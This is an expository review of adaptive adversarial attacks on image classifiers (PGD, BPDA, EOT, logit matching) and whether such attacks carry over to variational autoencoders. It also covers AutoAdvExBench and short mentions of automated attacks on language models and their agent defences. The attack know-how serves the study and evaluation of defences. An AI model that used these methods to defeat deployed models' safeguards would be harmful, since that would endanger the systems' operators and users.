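# Adaptive attacks on robust classifiers and whether they carry over to variational autoencoders

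## Variational autoencoders, adversarial inputs and the question left open

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or very different output. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known example, a photograph of a panda that an image-recognition network labelled correctly. With a faint pattern of noise added, the same network labelled the photograph a gibbon, with high confidence.

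Most research on the subject concerns classifiers, models that assign an image to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers have proposed many defences for classifiers, but most of those tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed using knowledge of how the defence works, turned out to protect very little. A variational autoencoder (VAE) instead compresses an image into a short vector and rebuilds the image from that vector. VAEs have adversarial inputs too, and defences against them, but researchers have tested those defences almost entirely with standard attacks. Two groups of researchers, one in 2020 and one in 2022, asked in print whether adaptive attacks would be as effective against VAE defences as they were against classifier defences.

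### Attacking a classifier

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) define an adversarial input for a classifier $f$ as an input $x'$ that is close to a natural input $x$ with true label $y$, but for which $f(x') \neq y$. This definition covers untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ in advance and wants $f(x') = t$.

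An adversarial input counts as close to the original if the change is within the attack radius, the largest change that the test allows. A norm measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ. In one of their attacks, Tramèr and colleagues allowed an L-infinity radius of 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they allowed 8/255.

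A claim of robustness holds only for the norm and radius it was made for. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) examined the most successful defence at the time, which did well in the L-infinity norm. In the L2 and L0 norms, changes as small as those that fool an undefended network also fooled the defence.

The rules must also specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients, which indicate whether making each pixel brighter or darker would push the model closer to a mistake. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

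The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the yardstick for classifiers. Despite its name, the attack climbs. It raises a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, by repeating one update:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

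Here $B$ is the set of all inputs within the attack radius of $x$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attack starts at a random point in $B$. Each step moves every pixel up or down by $\alpha$, whichever direction raises the loss, and then $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ moves the result back into $B$ if it has left. For the L-infinity norm, this projection clips each pixel to its allowed range. For other norms, the steepest direction under that norm replaces the sign function. The older fast gradient sign method takes only one such step.

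Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD was about as good as a gradient-based attack gets. They ran it on several test images, from 100,000 random starting points each, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients of the loss, though they conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist inside the radius. They tested normally trained networks and networks trained on PGD's own adversarial inputs, a technique called adversarial training. Unlike many later defences, neither kind contains a component that interferes with the gradient.

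### Fixed and adaptive attacks

PGD needs a loss whose increase helps the attack and a gradient that shows how to increase it. A defence can spoil either one without making the model more robust, so that the attack fails even though adversarial inputs exist. The distinction between fixed and adaptive attacks is therefore important in this literature. In a fixed attack, the tester applies a standard attack unchanged, whatever the defence. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fully specified and uses knowledge of how it works.

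People confuse this distinction with two others. An attacker can have every weight of a defended model and still run standard PGD on it, so white-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. PGD is an optimiser that can be used in adaptive attacks, and several of those that Tramèr and colleagues built run PGD on a loss designed for the specific defence. When a new loss was not enough, they used a few known techniques: replacing a part that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation (BPDA), averaging over a defence's random draws (EOT), and moving the model's internal representation of one input towards that of another (feature matching).

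With these tools they circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, taken from three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers who proposed these defences had already run some adaptive test on nearly all of them. They concluded, as an informal theorem, that for any given attack one can build a defence that stops that attack but is still not robust. If that is right, surviving a fixed attack is little more than a sanity check, whether or not the defended model is a classifier.

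### What a VAE computes

A VAE consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps an image $x$ to a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over latent codes $z$, the short vectors that represent images inside the model. This distribution is usually a bell curve in each coordinate, and the encoder outputs its means $\mu$ and variances $\sigma^2$. The decoder maps a code back to an image. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) used 20 numbers per code for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, so the code is a tight bottleneck.

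To reconstruct an image, the model samples a code from the encoder's distribution and decodes it. The code is computed as $z = \mu + \sigma \cdot \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a sample of standard noise. This keeps the randomness outside the network, so gradients can flow from the reconstruction through the code to the input pixels. VAE training relies on this gradient flow, and an attacker can use it too, because an undefended VAE is differentiable from end to end.

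Training raises the following objective, averaged over the training images:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big(\log p(x \mid z)\big) \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first part, the reconstruction term, is high when codes drawn for an image decode to something close to that image. The second part contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same. It compares the encoder's distribution with a fixed prior $p(z)$, normally a standard bell curve centred on zero. The KL term discourages the encoder from giving every training image its own remote, pinpoint location in the space of codes. Instead, the locations crowd towards the centre and overlap, so nearby codes tend to decode to similar images.

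The weight $\beta$ sets the balance. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE, whose objective is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the image. A larger $\beta$ gives a β-VAE. Several groups have proposed the β-VAE, or refinements of it, as a defence, but raising $\beta$ makes the output blurrier. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) reports a mean squared reconstruction error on MNIST of about 579 for an ordinary VAE and about 824 for a β-VAE with $\beta$ chosen for robustness.

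### Attacking a model that has no label to flip

*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a case in which someone would have reason to attack a VAE. Two people save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of images. The attacker cannot tamper with the connection but has a copy of the shared VAE. He puts an altered picture of a kitten on a web page, and the sender likes it and sends its latent code. The receiver's decoder then produces a different image, such as a request for money. The same could happen to surveillance footage that a system stores in compressed form and analyses later. Other systems never decode the latent code but pass it to another model, which may classify texts or control a reinforcement-learning agent. In those systems, changing the code is enough to cause harm.

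So the attacker has a choice of what to disturb: the latent code, the reconstruction, or the output of a later classifier that takes the code as its input. Kuzina and colleagues put all of these into one pair of formulas. Let $f$ be whichever part of the model the attacker goes after, $\delta$ the change to the image, $r$ the attack radius and $\Delta$ a measure of difference suited to the output of $f$. The untargeted attack looks for the change that moves the output as far as possible from where it was:

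$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \; \Delta\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

The targeted attack picks a second image $x^t$ and tries to make the model treat the first like the second:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le r} \; \Delta\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x^t)\big)$$

If $f$ is the encoder, $\Delta$ compares two probability distributions and is usually a KL divergence. For reconstructions, $\Delta$ can be a squared distance between images, and for a later classifier it can be the ordinary classification loss. Kuzina and colleagues compared several choices of $\Delta$ for the encoder and found none that was consistently best.

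The formulas for attacking an autoencoder resemble those for attacking a classifier, but there is no equivalent test for success. A classifier attack succeeds when the label changes, so one can search for the smallest distortion that changes it. For autoencoders, Tabacof and colleagues instead ran each attack at 100 different settings of the trade-off between a small input change and a good match to the target image, for 25 pairs of images, and plotted the whole curve.

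The curves were nearly straight until the attack saturated. Each improvement in the match required a proportional increase in distortion, and distortions of the size that mislead classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged. In classifiers, the probability of the wrong class jumped suddenly at some point, but Tabacof and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship in the scores that the last layer turns into probabilities. They suggest that classifiers are easier to attack partly because this layer turns a gradual change into a sudden one, and a VAE's output has no such layer. They tested small models on two simple datasets, so the degree of resistance may not generalise. Their explanation for the VAE's lack of a threshold seems to me to avoid this limitation, since it depends only on how the two kinds of output work.

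The lack of a clear criterion for success also makes failed attacks hard to interpret. Tabacof and colleagues tried to attack the reconstruction directly and only managed to blur it. Kos and colleagues tried what seemed to them to be the same attack and found it very successful. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) suggested that attacks on autoencoders had gone mostly unexplored because they are hard to perform and to assess.

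The untargeted objective can also mislead, because it compares the model's output on the perturbed input with its own output on the clean one. A VAE that returned the same grey smudge for every image would be useless but perfectly robust by this measure. Anyone who proposes a defence that lowers reconstruction quality, as a high $\beta$ does, therefore has to show that the attack became weaker for some reason other than the model getting worse.

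### Three roles for a generative model

A VAE is a generative model, which means it learns the distribution of its training data. Generative models have three roles in the literature on adversarial inputs, and it is easy to apply a conclusion about one role to another without noticing.

In the role just described, the attack targets the generative model itself and damages its codes or reconstructions. Hardly any adaptive attacks of this kind have been documented.

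A generative model can also be used as a classifier. Schott and colleagues trained a separate VAE for each of the ten MNIST digits and assigned a new image to the digit whose VAE found it most probable. Because the encoders are neural networks and as easy to fool as any other, they instead searched for the best latent code at test time by gradient descent through the decoder. Such a model outputs a label, so attacks on it can be scored like attacks on any other classifier. Schott and colleagues designed an attack around the structure of their own model and still reported state-of-the-art robustness, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented another VAE-based classifier, by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, as one of thirteen defenses they broke.

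In the remaining role, purification, the generative model cleans an image and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. Defense-GAN and PixelDefend, both from 2018, work this way. Schott and colleagues judged that none of the cleaning defences proposed by then had proved effective. They argued that the classifier behind the cleaning stage is as vulnerable as before, and that some natural-looking input will always reach it. This explanation doesn't apply to a standalone VAE, which has no second model behind it, so successful attacks on cleaning defences are rather weak evidence about how a defended VAE would fare.

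### The question in 2020 and in 2022

Tramèr and colleagues ended each of their case studies with exercises for the reader. After the one on the classifier by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, they asked whether some of their attacks would "translate to other generative classifiers", and cited work by Schott and colleagues and by Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019). The latter paper, *Disentangling Improves VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, was later retitled *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*.

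That second choice is odd, because the paper contains no classifier. Willetts and colleagues defended reconstructions of images of chairs and faces, and noted that these datasets have no clear classification task. They judged an attack by the lowest value its objective reached and by looking at the resulting pictures. The term "generative classifier" fits their model only loosely, though it fits Schott's exactly. Testing Schott's model means testing one more classifier, although its internal structure is unusual. With the model by Willetts and colleagues, the question is whether methods from the classifier literature work without labels, which is much harder to answer from the existing record.

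Here, an attack method "translates" to a new kind of model if someone can use it to construct adversarial inputs for that model. Transferability is an established term for a property of single inputs, where an image made to fool one network often fools another as well. An attack method could translate to VAEs even if no adversarial image transferred.

Kuzina and colleagues identified the same gap in work on VAEs. Their paper proposes a defence that adds a random sampling step after the encoder. In the discussion, they wrote that they had considered only PGD, like earlier work on attacking VAEs. They added that the more sophisticated adaptive methods for classifiers could potentially be applied to VAEs as well, but left this to future work. The remark slightly oversimplifies what had been done. Willetts and colleagues used a different optimiser, L-BFGS-B, and penalised the size of the change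 instead of fixing a radius. Kuzina and colleagues also ran one experiment in which the attacker knew about the sampling step. But the main results in both papers do rest on standard objectives and a standard optimiser.

Feature matching, one ingredient of these adaptive attacks, had been applied to VAEs years earlier. It goes back to work by Sabour and colleagues on the hidden layers of classifiers, which both Tabacof and colleagues and Kos and colleagues cited as the closest relative of their own attacks on the latent code. But the practice of studying a particular defence, finding the part it depends on, and designing the loss around that part had not been extended to VAEs. Tramèr and colleagues explicitly warned against treating their finished attacks as templates. On their view, anyone repeating their exercise for VAEs would have to start from the VAE defence and its weakest component,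 and might well end up with an attack unlike any of the thirteen.

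## How adaptive attacks on classifiers are built, and what they broke

If finished attacks make poor templates, researchers can still copy the process of finding them. Tramèr and colleagues complained that earlier work on breaking defences showed only the final, successful attack, and left out how researchers found it and what failed along the way. For each of the thirteen defences they studied, they therefore described their first guesses, failed attempts and final attack in order.

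### From reading the defence to a working attack

The attacker starts by reading the paper and the source code, looking for a reason why the original test might have missed adversarial inputs. Tramèr and colleagues often learned more from the code than from the theory. In the original test of one detector, "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", attacks using two different losses succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, although these losses normally perform within a few percentage points of each other. Tramèr and colleagues traced the gap to the code, which used a custom version of PGD that did not take the sign of the gradient. When a classifier is confident, the gradient of the weaker loss can shrink to a hundred-thousandth or less, so the attack hardly changed many of the images.

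Next comes the choice of a loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found that several published tests had used losses without this property. A defence by Yin, Kolouri and Rohde shows what goes wrong. It has one detector per class, gives the image to the class whose detector returns the highest score $h_i(x)$, and rejects the image if even that score is low. To test it, its creators raised the highest score among the wrong classes:

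$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

Suppose the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. An attack that pushes these scores to 9 and 8 has raised its loss from 3 to 8, and the classifier still gives the right answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a target class $t$ and raised

$$L_t(x') = h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x')$$

which is positive exactly when the classifier outputs $t$. In the example it goes from −2 to −1, so it correctly shows that the attack has not succeeded yet. Once $L_t$ passes a small margin, the attack raises $h_t$ alone, so that the detector doesn't reject the image. They ran this for every wrong class in turn and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

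Even with a good loss, an attack can fail if it is poorly optimised. Pang and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks to make diverse predictions, and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 0.01. The design doesn't interfere with gradients, but they had run PGD for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues made the steps three times larger, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Three runs from different random starts brought it to 7%. For the remaining images, they switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves back towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times reduced it to zero.

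If an attack fails, the attacker finds out why, changes the loss or the optimiser and tries again. Tramèr and colleagues kept each attack as close as they could to plain gradient descent, mainly because there are few possible explanations to check when a simple attack fails.

### Repairing a gradient

All of this requires a gradient that points in a useful direction. The design of some defences deprives the attacker of such a gradient, an effect that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They found three causes. Gradients shatter when the defence contains a non-differentiable or numerically unstable step. They become random when the defence makes random choices at test time. They vanish or explode when the defence runs a network in a long loop, because the computation then behaves like an extremely deep network.

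Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with shattered gradients. Take a defence that applies a preprocessing step $g$ before the classifier $f$. The attacker runs $f(g(x))$ normally in the forward direction. In the backward direction, where the chain rule calls for the derivative of $g$, the attacker uses a smooth stand-in for $g$. Many preprocessing steps return something close to their input, and for these the identity function, whose derivative is 1, is good enough:

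$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth. Brightnesses of 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect on the classifier. The gradient is therefore zero, and standard PGD would leave the pixel where it is. If the loss rises with the rounded pixel at a slope of 2, the true gradient is 2 × 0 = 0. An attack that replaces the derivative of the rounding step with that of the identity function gets 2 × 1 = 2 instead, and raises the pixel. After three steps of 0.01, the pixel has gone from 0.43 to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5. The attacker has changed the pixel by 0.03, less than the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, but the classifier's input changes by 0.1.

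Athalye and colleagues used the identity stand-in this way against bit-depth reduction, a form of pixel rounding that Guo and colleagues had tested along with four other image transformations. The stand-in should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass against two other defences, the attack failed completely on one and became many times weaker on the other. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only on functions that are already almost differentiable, and that the attacker has to account for this when designing the loss.

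For random gradients there is expectation over transformation (EOT). If $r$ stands for the random choices of the defence, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from $n$ draws:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f_r(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

If five draws give one pixel the gradients +3, −1, +2, −2 and +3, their average is +1, so the attacker should increase the pixel's value. Two of the five gradients are negative, so an attacker using a single draw would have a two in five chance of moving the pixel the wrong way, and the same kind of error would affect thousands of other pixels at every step.

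Athalye and colleagues defeated a defence that switches off random neurons. They used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random draws, and ten draws per step were enough. Xie and colleagues had defended a classifier by randomly resizing and padding its input, and had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and EOT reduced that to zero.

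The averaging has to happen at the right point in the attack. The Mixup Inference paper tested its defence, which blends each image with randomly chosen others, by averaging the final results of several PGD runs. Each of those runs had failed, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that an average of failed attacks is unlikely to be much better than the individual attacks. They instead averaged over the random blends within each step of a single attack.

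Attackers handle vanishing and exploding gradients with a change of variables. If the defence transforms the input with an optimisation loop $g$, the attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop does not change, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker then searches over $z$ instead of images and does not need the gradient of the loop.

### Nine defences and five warning signs

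Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on the nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, including PixelDefend, and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below the level its creators had claimed.

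Thermometer encoding, one of the six, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer. This step can't be differentiated. Buckman and colleagues designed an attack for it and reported 50% accuracy at a radius of 0.031, or 80% with adversarial training added. BPDA reduced the 50% to 0% and the 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone reaches about 50%, so adding the encoding made the model weaker, as it had been trained only against Buckman and colleagues' less effective attack.

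Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient is misleading the tester:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one, which has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the attack radius finds adversarial inputs where the gradient finds none.
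- A much larger radius does not make the attack succeed more often.

These checks are easy to run, and several need no knowledge of the defence. The list was published with the caveat that it may not cover every case. For example, it does not cover an attack that computes its gradient correctly but optimises the wrong objective.

### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann published a detector under this title in 2019. They had tested it against an attack that took its randomness into account, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear red flags in the results. The detector rests on the idea that adversarial inputs are more sensitive to noise than ordinary images. It works with the logits $z(x)$, the scores that a classifier gives each class before it turns them into probabilities. If $y$ is the predicted class and $i$ another one, the detector adds random noise $\eta$ to the image many times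 and measures how much of its lead over $i$ the predicted class loses on average:

$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \big(z(x)_y - z(x)_i\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[z(x+\eta)_y - z(x+\eta)_i\big]$$

If the loss exceeds a threshold for any class $i$, the detector rejects the image.

Some made-up numbers show why the detector catches standard attacks. On a clean photograph, the predicted class might lead by 4, and by 3.5 under noise, a loss of 0.5. PGD keeps raising the score of the wrong class, so that class might lead by 20, and by only 3 under noise, a loss of 17. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change stop just past the boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.2, and the noise pushes the image back into its original class. Roth and colleagues had also tried PGD with EOT, which makes the wrong class hold up better under noise, but the leads were still abnormally large and the detector caught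 most of the images.

A successful attack therefore has to produce an image that is wrong but whose scores look ordinary. The simplest way to get ordinary scores is to copy them from an ordinary image. This is feature matching. The attacker takes a clean image $x_t$ from another class and some internal representation $\phi$ of the model, and solves

$$\min_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \; \big\| \phi(x') - \phi(x_t) \big\|_2^2$$

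Any statistic that the defence computes from $\phi$ will then be close to its value for $x_t$, so the attacker does not have to include it in the loss. Here Tramèr and colleagues used the logits, $\phi(x) = z(x)$. If $\phi$ is instead a VAE's encoder, this method is the targeted attack on the latent code.

Roth and colleagues had claimed that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Logit matching fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the attacked images. A version of the detector that uses ten sources of noise and thousands of evaluations per image caught 10%. Tramèr and colleagues then added EOT to the matching objective, so that the scores also matched under noise. Detection fell to 0%, which is lower than the detector's false alarm rate on clean images. Roth and colleagues had also used EOT, but they had averaged the gradient of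 the wrong loss.

The attack may depend on the classifier being undefended. Engstrom and colleagues had shown that adversarially trained networks make it hard to match the logits of another class within a small radius. Tramèr and colleagues expected logit matching to fail against the same detector on such a network, but left that combination for readers to test.

### Thirteen defences, and how much a break proves

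Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no defences were tested adaptively in 2017, a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. Of the thirteen defences they examined, three had no explicit adaptive test, and the other ten had one that turned out to be too weak. Often a defence's creators had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering what kind of attack their own defence required.

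Besides simplicity, the study lists six recurring themes. The attacks already described use two of them, changing the objective and keeping the loss consistent. Another is to attack the whole defence. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas compressed images before classifying them, and tested this defence on adversarial inputs made for the classifier without compression. They claimed over 75% accuracy when the attacker could change 55 pixels of an MNIST digit. When the attack included the compression step, changing a median of 14.8 pixels was enough to fool the classifier, about the same as for an undefended network.

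A complicated defence may depend on only one of its parts, and the attacker should then find that part. Verma and Swami combined many networks through an error-correcting code and reported 57% accuracy. Most of the apparent robustness came from a numerically unstable chain of exponentials and logarithms. Without that chain, and with a better-behaved loss, accuracy dropped below 20%, and several routine refinements took it under 5%. The VAE-based classifier among the thirteen also depended far more on one part than on the rest.

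The attacker should also try other optimisers. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng built a network whose output deliberately jumps, so that the gradient at any point is valid only very close to that point. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by averaging the slope over 20,000 random points around the image and following that average. The last theme is that defenders should use a strong adaptive attack when they combine a defence with adversarial training. Otherwise the combination can be weaker than adversarial training alone, as happened with thermometer encoding.

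They do not treat the themes as rules. Against an ensemble of low-precision networks that decides by majority vote, they first tried a loss they knew was inconsistent, and it reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

The word "circumvented" covers very different outcomes. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, all at a radius of about 8/255 except for the diverse ensemble, which has a radius of 0.01:

| Defence | Accuracy under its creators' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
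|---|---|---|
| Deliberate jumps, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net (drops pixels at random and reconstructs them) | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| One detector per class | 55% | 37% |

The first three defences retain almost no robustness. Mixup Inference keeps 43.9%, but the underlying network, itself adversarially trained, keeps 42.5% without it, so the defence adds only 1.4 percentage points. The per-class detectors retain some robustness, but less than ordinary adversarial training provides. Tramèr and colleagues say they wanted to show that the original tests were inadequate, and they add that some of these ideas might still have merit in another form.

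Each figure in the last column is the accuracy left after a successful attack, and it is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because anyone can check that the adversarial inputs lie within the radius and that the model gets them wrong. A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, since a better attack may exist. Athalye and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, because the attacker needs only one method that works, while the defender has to show that none can.

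There can still be reasons to think a ceiling is close to the truth. For the per-class detectors, Tramèr and colleagues note that the defence and the attack are both simple, and that using more steps and more random starts lowered accuracy by only one further percentage point. They add that without a proof the question remains empirical.

Breaking all thirteen defences also doesn't show that every defence would fall. The thirteen were chosen to illustrate different ideas rather than sampled at random, although they were selected beforehand and every case is reported. In the 2018 set, the two kinds of adversarial training held up.

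### Can a program do the adapting?

Tramèr and colleagues argued that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand, and that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively. As evidence, they cited the results of AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks by Croce and Hein. It had been run on four of the thirteen defences, and on two of these it succeeded only partially, while the handmade attacks succeeded completely. It also could not be applied directly to detectors.

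AutoAttack doesn't adapt, though, so its failures are little evidence about a tool that does. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built an adaptive tool in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They noticed that published adaptive attacks mostly recombine the same parts, and sorted these parts into attack algorithms with their settings, changes to the network such as BPDA or the removal of a layer, and loss functions. Their program first looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack, by trying BPDA at every possible place and removing each removable layer in turn. It then searches for a sequence of attacks, trying many candidates on a few images and the most promising ones on more. Each new attack concentrates on the images that the earlier ones failed on.

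The program clearly outperformed AutoAttack on ten of 24 defences, finding between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial inputs. On the other fourteen, it found attacks that were about as strong and typically ran twice as fast. It gained almost nothing on five top-ranked adversarially trained models, as one would expect if their robustness is real.

The comparison with handmade attacks is more informative, and the results are mixed. Stutz and colleagues had reduced their own detector-based defence to 31.6% accuracy with a custom attack. The program reduced it to 39.5% with a sequence of three attacks and 26.9% with eight. On two of the thirteen defences from the 2020 study, the program fell slightly short of the handmade attacks. It left 2.3% accuracy on the network with deliberate jumps, where an attack that Yao and colleagues had withheld from the search leaves 0.16%, and 3.1% on "Turning a Weakness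 into a Strength", where the handmade attack leaves none. Yao and colleagues claim to have automated only part of the process, and write that such a search still cannot find truly new attacks.

Language-model agents can in principle do the other part too, since they can read the code and write any attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 51 implementations of published defences. Two of the five researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had also worked on the 2020 study. The team narrowed nearly all the papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years down to 46 whose code they could still run. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which implement similar ideas in short, clean code. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what it is on clean images.

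The agent has to get the defended model to run, make it differentiable, take one gradient step to check that the direction is useful, and then extend this to a full iterative attack. When it used the model that did best on real code in the first round of tests, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Nearly all the failures at the second stage involved defences with a component that has no simple smooth substitute, which is the situation BPDA is meant for. In one case the agent invented a gradient that just added up the input pixels. No agent that ran into obfuscated gradients at the last stage found the right fix.

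The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher success rates, with the strongest ensemble of agents breaking 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real-world defences. On its own, Claude Opus 4 (2025) breaks 30% of the real-world defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, although the two do about equally well on the exercises. Much of the difficulty comes from old and messy code. In the first round, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library. Newer models have overtaken the ones in these tests, so 37% is best read as a lower limit on what agents can do. The upper limit is unknown because some of the 51 defences may be robust.

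Results on language models suggest the same. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised algorithms for attacking these models that beat more than thirty existing attacks, but the agents did much worse without a library of earlier methods to build on. The automated attacks in *AutoDojo* (2026) roughly doubled the attack success rate against one defence for language-model agents but achieved little against two others.

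So the 2020 claim holds only in part. Nobody has built a tool whose failure to break a defence would show that the defence is robust, and the asymmetry between attack and defence gives no reason to expect one. But programs now do much of the adapting that Tramèr and colleagues reserved for experts, at least where the components of the attack are already known.

Both kinds of automation also need a measure of whether an attack has worked. Carlini and colleagues chose image classifiers partly because a computer can check success by counting wrong labels, and most of the losses in Yao and colleagues' search are functions of class scores. VAEs have no agreed test for a successful attack, so someone would have to define one before automating attacks on them.

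## Fixed-attack experiments on VAEs, and why adaptive ones did not follow

With no label to flip, anyone who attacks a VAE has to decide what counts as damage, and that decision determines the loss. An overview that Kuzina and colleagues published in 2022 covers the five kinds of loss that researchers have mostly used:

| Attack | Aim | Usual measure of difference | Parts of the model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
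| Latent matching | Make the encoding resemble that of a target image | KL divergence | Encoder |
| Output matching | Make the reconstruction resemble a target image | Squared distance between images | Encoder and decoder |
| Maximum damage | Move the reconstruction as far as possible from the clean one | Squared distance between images | Encoder and decoder |
| Encoder attack | Move the encoding as far as possible from the clean one | Symmetric KL divergence | Encoder |
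| Classifier attack | Change the label that a classifier gives to the latent code | Classification loss | Encoder and classifier |

*Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2021) used a symmetric KL divergence, which averages the divergences computed in each direction. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, it equals $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A shift of 0.3 therefore gives 4.5 if $\sigma$ is 0.1, but only 0.045 if $\sigma$ is 1. By this measure, a model with wide encoder distributions looks more stable than one with narrow distributions, even if the same shift changes the decoded picture just as much.

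Kos and colleagues introduced the classifier attack in 2017. They froze a finished generative model, trained a small classifier on its latent codes, and attacked the two together. As they pointed out, this lets researchers use any existing classifier attack against a VAE. However, the method has a weakness that showed up in the first experiments.

### How researchers score an attack

Later papers most often score attacks on reconstructions with the multi-scale structural similarity index (MSSSIM). It compares two images at several resolutions and returns a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means they are the same. In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues used it for three comparisons. The attacked image should be very similar to the original, but its reconstruction should be unlike the original's reconstruction. In a targeted attack, the attacked image's reconstruction should also be similar to the target's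 reconstruction.

When an attack targets a classifier that takes a VAE's latent codes as input, the usual score is adversarial accuracy, the share of images on which the attack fails. Ordinary classifiers are scored the same way, but adversarial accuracy does not measure how the attack affects the VAE's reconstructed images.

Kos and colleagues also used labels to score the reconstructed images. They reconstructed the attacked image, encoded the reconstruction, and classified the new code. Classifying the first code is not enough, because it can fool the classifier and still decode to the right digit. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues objected in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* that this method needs labelled data and checks only the class of the output, not whether it looks like the target.

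Their own score reduces the trade-off curves of Tabacof and colleagues to a single number. For each pair of images, they ran the attack with 51 different penalties on the size of the change, rescaled both axes of the resulting curve so that 0 and 1 marked the sensible limits, and took the area under it. An area close to 1 means that the output stayed far from the target however much the attacker distorted the input. The score doesn't require a definition of success, but it can't show whether any one attack would have deceived somebody.

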